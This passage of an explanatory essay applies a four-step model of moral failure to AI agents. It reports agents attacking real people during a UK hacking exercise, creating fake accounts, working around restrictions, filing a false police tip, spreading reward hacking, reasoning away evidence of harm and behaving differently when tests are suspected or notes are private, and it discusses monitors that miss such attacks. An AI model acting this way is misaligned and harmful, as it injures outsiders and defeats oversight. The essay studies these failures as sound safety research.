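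Results also varied widely between similar outings. Models avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They tended to do better on activities whose effects on animals get more attention in news, searches and Wikipedia (a correlation of .58 across the 13 scenarios). This suggests that models may recognize a familiar controversy more readily than they infer that an animal could suffer, but 13 scenarios are a weak basis for a general conclusion.

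Other tests score what a model says instead of what it books. One of the 13 criteria in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) is whether a model mentions large-scale harm to animals when the prompt does not. *MANTA* (Lu, Luong and Chen, 2026) tests whether models maintain their concern for animals when later messages use economic, social or authority-based arguments against it. A model that gives in to these arguments may still have noticed the ethical issue.

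Tests of ordinary conversation also have trouble separating a failure to notice an ethical risk from a poor response to it. *EthicMind* (2026) uses a ten-point scale for whether a chatbot identifies and addresses ethical risks that a user only implies, and its lowest scores cover both kinds of failure. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), chatbots including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B did best in harmless conversations and had the most trouble with serious illegality and minor violations. Those scores combine several qualities of a reply. The paper describes some of the failures as refusals or generic moralizing, and a chatbot that moralizes has usually noticed that something is wrong.

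*Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026), which examined answers to questions about reproductive medicine, gives a clearer example of not noticing. One proposal involved conception between immediate family members, and one of the best-performing models encouraged the plan without identifying this as a problem. The paper suggests that such errors may be rare, but this one shows that a model with good overall scores can miss an issue that almost anyone would see.

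Even a single sentence of context can act as a cue. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers asked Claude to build an experiment that would put AI models in rigged situations to study signs of distress. In different versions of the request, they gave no reason for the research, described distress as a safety risk, or said that such states could matter for the models' welfare. They never suggested that the experiment itself might cause harm. When the request mentioned welfare, Claude raised more concerns about the experiment and more often added protections, such as a way for the models to leave. In both this study and the travel result, models did more about a possible harm when the prompt named the general subject.

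Tests of unprompted noticing also need cases in which nothing is wrong. A model that added an ethical warning to every summary would catch Maya's rounding rule, but it would also warn her about a new font, and she would soon stop reading the warnings. EthicMind allows for harmless cases by letting the evaluator mark a message as containing no ethical risk. A fuller test could give models many lists of software changes, half of them harmless, ask only for summaries, and count missed problems and false alarms.

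## Where AI agents fail: noticing, judging, choosing or carrying out

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to complete a task on its own. When an agent does something harmful, its developers can learn more about what happened than anyone could about the recall office at Ford. They have a record of the agent's actions and written reasoning, and they can restart it from any point in that record with one fact changed. They can use this to investigate which of Rest's four steps (noticing, judging, choosing and carrying out) went wrong.

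### Five questions about a bad act

Suppose Maya's phone company gives her job to an agent and tells it to release the update by Friday. The agent approves all 30 changes, including the rounding rule that overcharges customers. The company could then ask:

1. Did the agent mention the overcharging unprompted?
2. If the company restarts the agent just before the approval and asks what the change does to customers, does it name the overcharging?
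3. Does it call the overcharging wrong?
4. Does it approve the rule when there is a deadline to meet, but reject it when there is none?
5. Did it try to stop the change and fail?

| What the company finds | Where the agent probably failed | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| It never mentioned customers, but after one question it names the problem and rejects the rule | Noticing | Make it state the cost to customers before each approval |
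| It cannot name the problem even when asked | Noticing, for lack of knowledge | Give it the customers' contracts |
| It names the overcharging and calls it acceptable | Judging | State the rule and the reason for it |
| It calls the overcharging wrong, but approves it to meet the deadline | Choosing | Change the target, retrain the agent or block the action |
| It tries to reject the rule, but the form only lets it approve | Carrying out | Give it a way to refuse or to call a person |

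A correct answer to the second or third question shows only that the agent can recognize the problem when prompted. What it does next is more informative. If it now rejects the rule, it had probably overlooked the customers. If it says that the rule cheats them but still approves it, drawing its attention to them was not enough to change its decision.

### An attack during a UK test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking exercise in which several models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and some safety filters off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that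 its own model, Claude Mythos 5, did so in 9 of 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

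Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", meaning invented characters in the exercise. If it believed they were invented, its first mistake was factual. An actor who fires a loaded gun he believes is a prop may be to blame for not checking, but he has not overlooked an ethical issue in the same way as someone who forgets that guns hurt people. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute was unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

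To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident without internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and replaced words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. In some runs, the model continued the task for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its actions. In others, the researchers asked it about the situation.

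When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it kept attacking in every run, even when given all 16 clarifications. Its answers suggest that it could recognize the issue and that it judged the attack to be wrong. Missing information cannot explain its conduct either, because the summary contained the facts.

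The model could still have failed to use those facts while working. Among the models that attacked, the share of attacking runs containing any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems ranged from 11% to 57%. In the rest, the models resembled the hurried seminary students who said they had not realized that the man in the doorway needed help. In some runs that did contain such reasoning, a model raised the possibility of harm and then dismissed it, which is closer to moral disengagement. In one, Mythos 5 noted that a real user was active in a discussion it planned to tamper with, but called the setup "presumably staged".

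Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. With it, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs, whereas sixteen facts about the victim had stopped none. The prohibition may have worked by bringing the issue to the model's attention, or by giving it a rule that outweighed the task. Either way, the result supports stating limits explicitly. The institute had not explicitly prohibited deceiving outsiders. According to Cyber Daily, the institute said it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which teaches them to act as intended, needed such instructions.

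In the replay, Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. This result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the clear mismatch between answers and actions remained in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Similar acts, different failures

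Anthropic had already examined four other incidents in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026). In each, an outside partner built a hacking exercise and told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. All four models broke into real systems, but they seem to have failed in different ways.

| Model | What happened | Closest failure in Rest's terms |
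|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | Checked whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a copy, and stopped when it realized its mistake | Noticing |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack | Judging |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept explaining away signs that the internet was real, and published a malicious software package | Choosing, which also affected what it noticed |
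| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Possibly carrying out |

The evidence for a failure of judgment is strongest for Opus 4.7. When Anthropic replayed parts of its run with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Telling it that the company was real would not have helped, because it already knew. It is less certain that the research model's failure was one of noticing. It stopped when it discovered the truth, but in most replays it carried on. Anthropic has studied the Opus 4.6 incident less closely than the others. If that model did try to stop and could not, a reliable way to abandon a task might have helped more than further ethics training.

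The Mythos 5 case came close to the follow-up test, in which an agent names the problem and then continues or stops. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model about real-world harm. When the model admitted some possibility of harm, usually a small one, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it backed away from the admission and said that everything was simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or scale back. The model cannot have continued simply because it had not thought of the harm, since the question had just raised it.

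One exchange in the original run shows the same pattern without a question prompting it. The model remarked that a security check "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it recognized that uploading the package to the real internet would be an attack and correctly judged that this was not okay, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation, which gave it a reason to continue.

Anthropic tested how good that reason was by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly said so for only 1% during the run. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the researchers asked the copies whether each result was real but had not asked the model during the run. But the model described 72% of the results as simulated, so the missing question explains only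 part of the difference. The model's instructions also said it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to think the results were simulated that the copies lacked.

In October 2026, Anthropic described milder behavior in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent that works around a restriction has evidently noticed it, but may not have considered why someone put it there. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. Restarting the model from a point before the submission and asking who would read the tip could show whether it had thought of the detectives.

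### Reminders that wear off

Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge harm as its run went on. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in about 88% of its answers to Anthropic's questions. This fell to about 15% by its 250th action, and to near zero when it published the package more than a thousand actions later.

This resembles Gioia's growing detachment at Ford, but the cause must be different, because a model's parameters do not change during a run. Only the text it works from changes, and much of that text is its own earlier reasoning. The share of answers acknowledging harm jumped back to about 40% after software replaced the history with a summary for the second time. The first summary had produced no such recovery, so shortening the history does not reliably restore a model's caution.

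Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were part of the exercise. When the reminder came immediately before the next action, the model stopped 90% of the time. When the model took one turn in between, it stopped 55% of the time, and after three turns, 40%. Without any reminder, it never stopped. A company that uses agents should therefore put the warning right before the risky step, as it would a checklist for people, and not only at the start of the task.

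Misleading labels cannot be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 still attacked in the replays of the UK incident, where the researchers had removed the word "persona".

The task itself may have pushed the models toward breaking limits. UK AISI said it had set up the exercise incorrectly, with no apparent solution. According to Cyber Daily, this pushed the models toward more transgressive solutions. The same may be true of a business simulation in which Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. To show that the target the models were given caused this behavior, researchers would have to change only the target. They could run the hacking exercise with and without a permitted solution, or reward the simulated business for profit in some runs and for accurate accounts in others.

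### Cheating that spreads among agents

Agents increasingly work in teams, where they can learn from one another's misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), by Sumer Vaid, tests this in 17 preregistered experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means using a trick to get a task marked as successful instead of doing what the task asks. In one experiment, teams of 4 or 16 agents worked through 17 problems over three rounds. After each round, the agents saw what every teammate had submitted and whether the system had accepted it.

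Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. The cheating also carried over to new tasks.

After a cheat is accepted, an agent may stop noticing the ethical issue, judge that the rules allow the trick, or choose it as a quick route to success. If agents were mainly learning what the rules allowed, a rejected cheat should have taught them that the trick was forbidden, but rejection did little to prevent cheating. Asking agents whether the trick was honest before they submitted anything would help distinguish a failure to notice the issue from a choice to take the quick route.

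The closest human parallel is the normalization of deviance at NASA, but that took years, while one example of cheating was often enough for these agents. Since rejecting a cheat did little good, it may be safer to remove cheats from the shared record before other agents read it. A July 2026 summary from UK AISI suggests that there would be many to remove, as it reported cheating in all of the institute's evaluations of hacking ability.

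### When a person hands over the lie

Sometimes an agent cheats because a person has asked it to without quite saying so. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Nils Köbis and his colleagues used die-rolling tasks in which people earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12–16% were when they could have a machine report for them by setting it a broad goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

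A person who asks a machine for profit never has to state a false number, and the instruction does not mention lying, so neither the person nor the machine may notice an ethical issue. But people may also prefer a vague instruction because they know what it will produce and would rather not say it. Researchers could check by asking people, before they choose a goal, what a machine told to seek profit will report if the die shows a two. Those who predict a six understand that asking for profit means asking for a false report.

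Language models carried out openly dishonest instructions far more often than human helpers did. Warnings reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it, and the most effective ones prohibited the specific form of cheating in that task. This fits the UK replay, where a direct prohibition worked better than information about the victim.

### Can a model's reasoning be trusted?

Much of this diagnosis depends on what models write about themselves, and their written reasoning may not be what drove their actions. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims from the model's statements alone. Its later tests are another reason for caution, because Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to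 ordinary questions but in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read.

This makes the first of the five questions the weakest. An agent that mentions the victim has registered the victim in some way, but an agent may also register the victim without mentioning them.

Researchers can partly avoid relying on whether a model's explanation is sincere by changing the evidence and watching what the model does. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. When a message stated outright that the system was live and on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

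A weakness of these tests is that a replay starts after the model has begun to misbehave, so it may continue partly because of what is already in the record. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found weak evidence that the model sometimes expressed more confidence than its internal state reflected. However, the tools Anthropic used to read that activity can produce made-up explanations.

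### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it identifies a situation as a test of its ethics. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes an Anthropic report in which the company withheld full results from one set of tests because Claude Haiku 4.5 had clearly recognized that it was being tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they built 100 new simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for the other six models. Later Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that the exercise was testing their alignment, so the improvement may reflect either better behavior or recognition of the test. Mythos 5's result is easier to interpret because the model suspected an alignment test in only 2% of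 runs.

Suspicion can also mislead in the other direction, because a model that thinks its victims are fictional may do things it would not do to real people. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. The researchers still advise treating harmful conduct in simulations as important evidence, because Mythos 5 used the same argument about a real person in the UK incident.

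Even when an agent behaves well, its reasons matter. When Opus 5 did not go through with an attack, it mostly reasoned that attacking was harmful or not allowed. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the main reason it gave in its reasoning was practical obstacles. An agent like that might attack if it became more skilled or the target became easier, and evaluators could not have seen that risk from a score of 0% alone.

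### What "choosing" means in a model

Rest called the third component motivation, but it is unclear whether a language model wants anything. Motivation can instead be defined by behavior. If an agent has the same facts and gives the same moral verdict across cases, but breaks a limit only when that helps it finish the task, the task has outweighed the verdict. This is enough to choose a remedy to test, but it does not explain what happened inside the model.

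Järviniemi and colleagues use the phrase "motivated reasoning" for Mythos 5. When they asked the models whether the maintainer was real, they counted 15 kinds of bad argument in the answers. Every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would have supported both conclusions. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file meant for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers also keep such files. It sometimes argued that the maintainer could not be an outsider because a proper exercise would never authorize an attack on one, which uses a correct moral rule as a reason to ignore that rule.

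The researchers suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model complete its task. Anthropic found no single cause and saw no rise in biased reasoning during training, but it did find that adding more alignment exercises reduced such reasoning. Or Mythos 5 may have learned to answer direct questions well without learning to apply those answers during long tasks. In that case it may never have weighed the victim against the task, and the remedy would be to train it on long tasks in which nobody asks about ethics. Nursing students face the same problem of transfer when they leave the classroom.

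Whatever the cause, outside safeguards can limit the damage. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the recent incidents was a lack of monitoring. But Anthropic found that one monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to treat the victims as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the attack.
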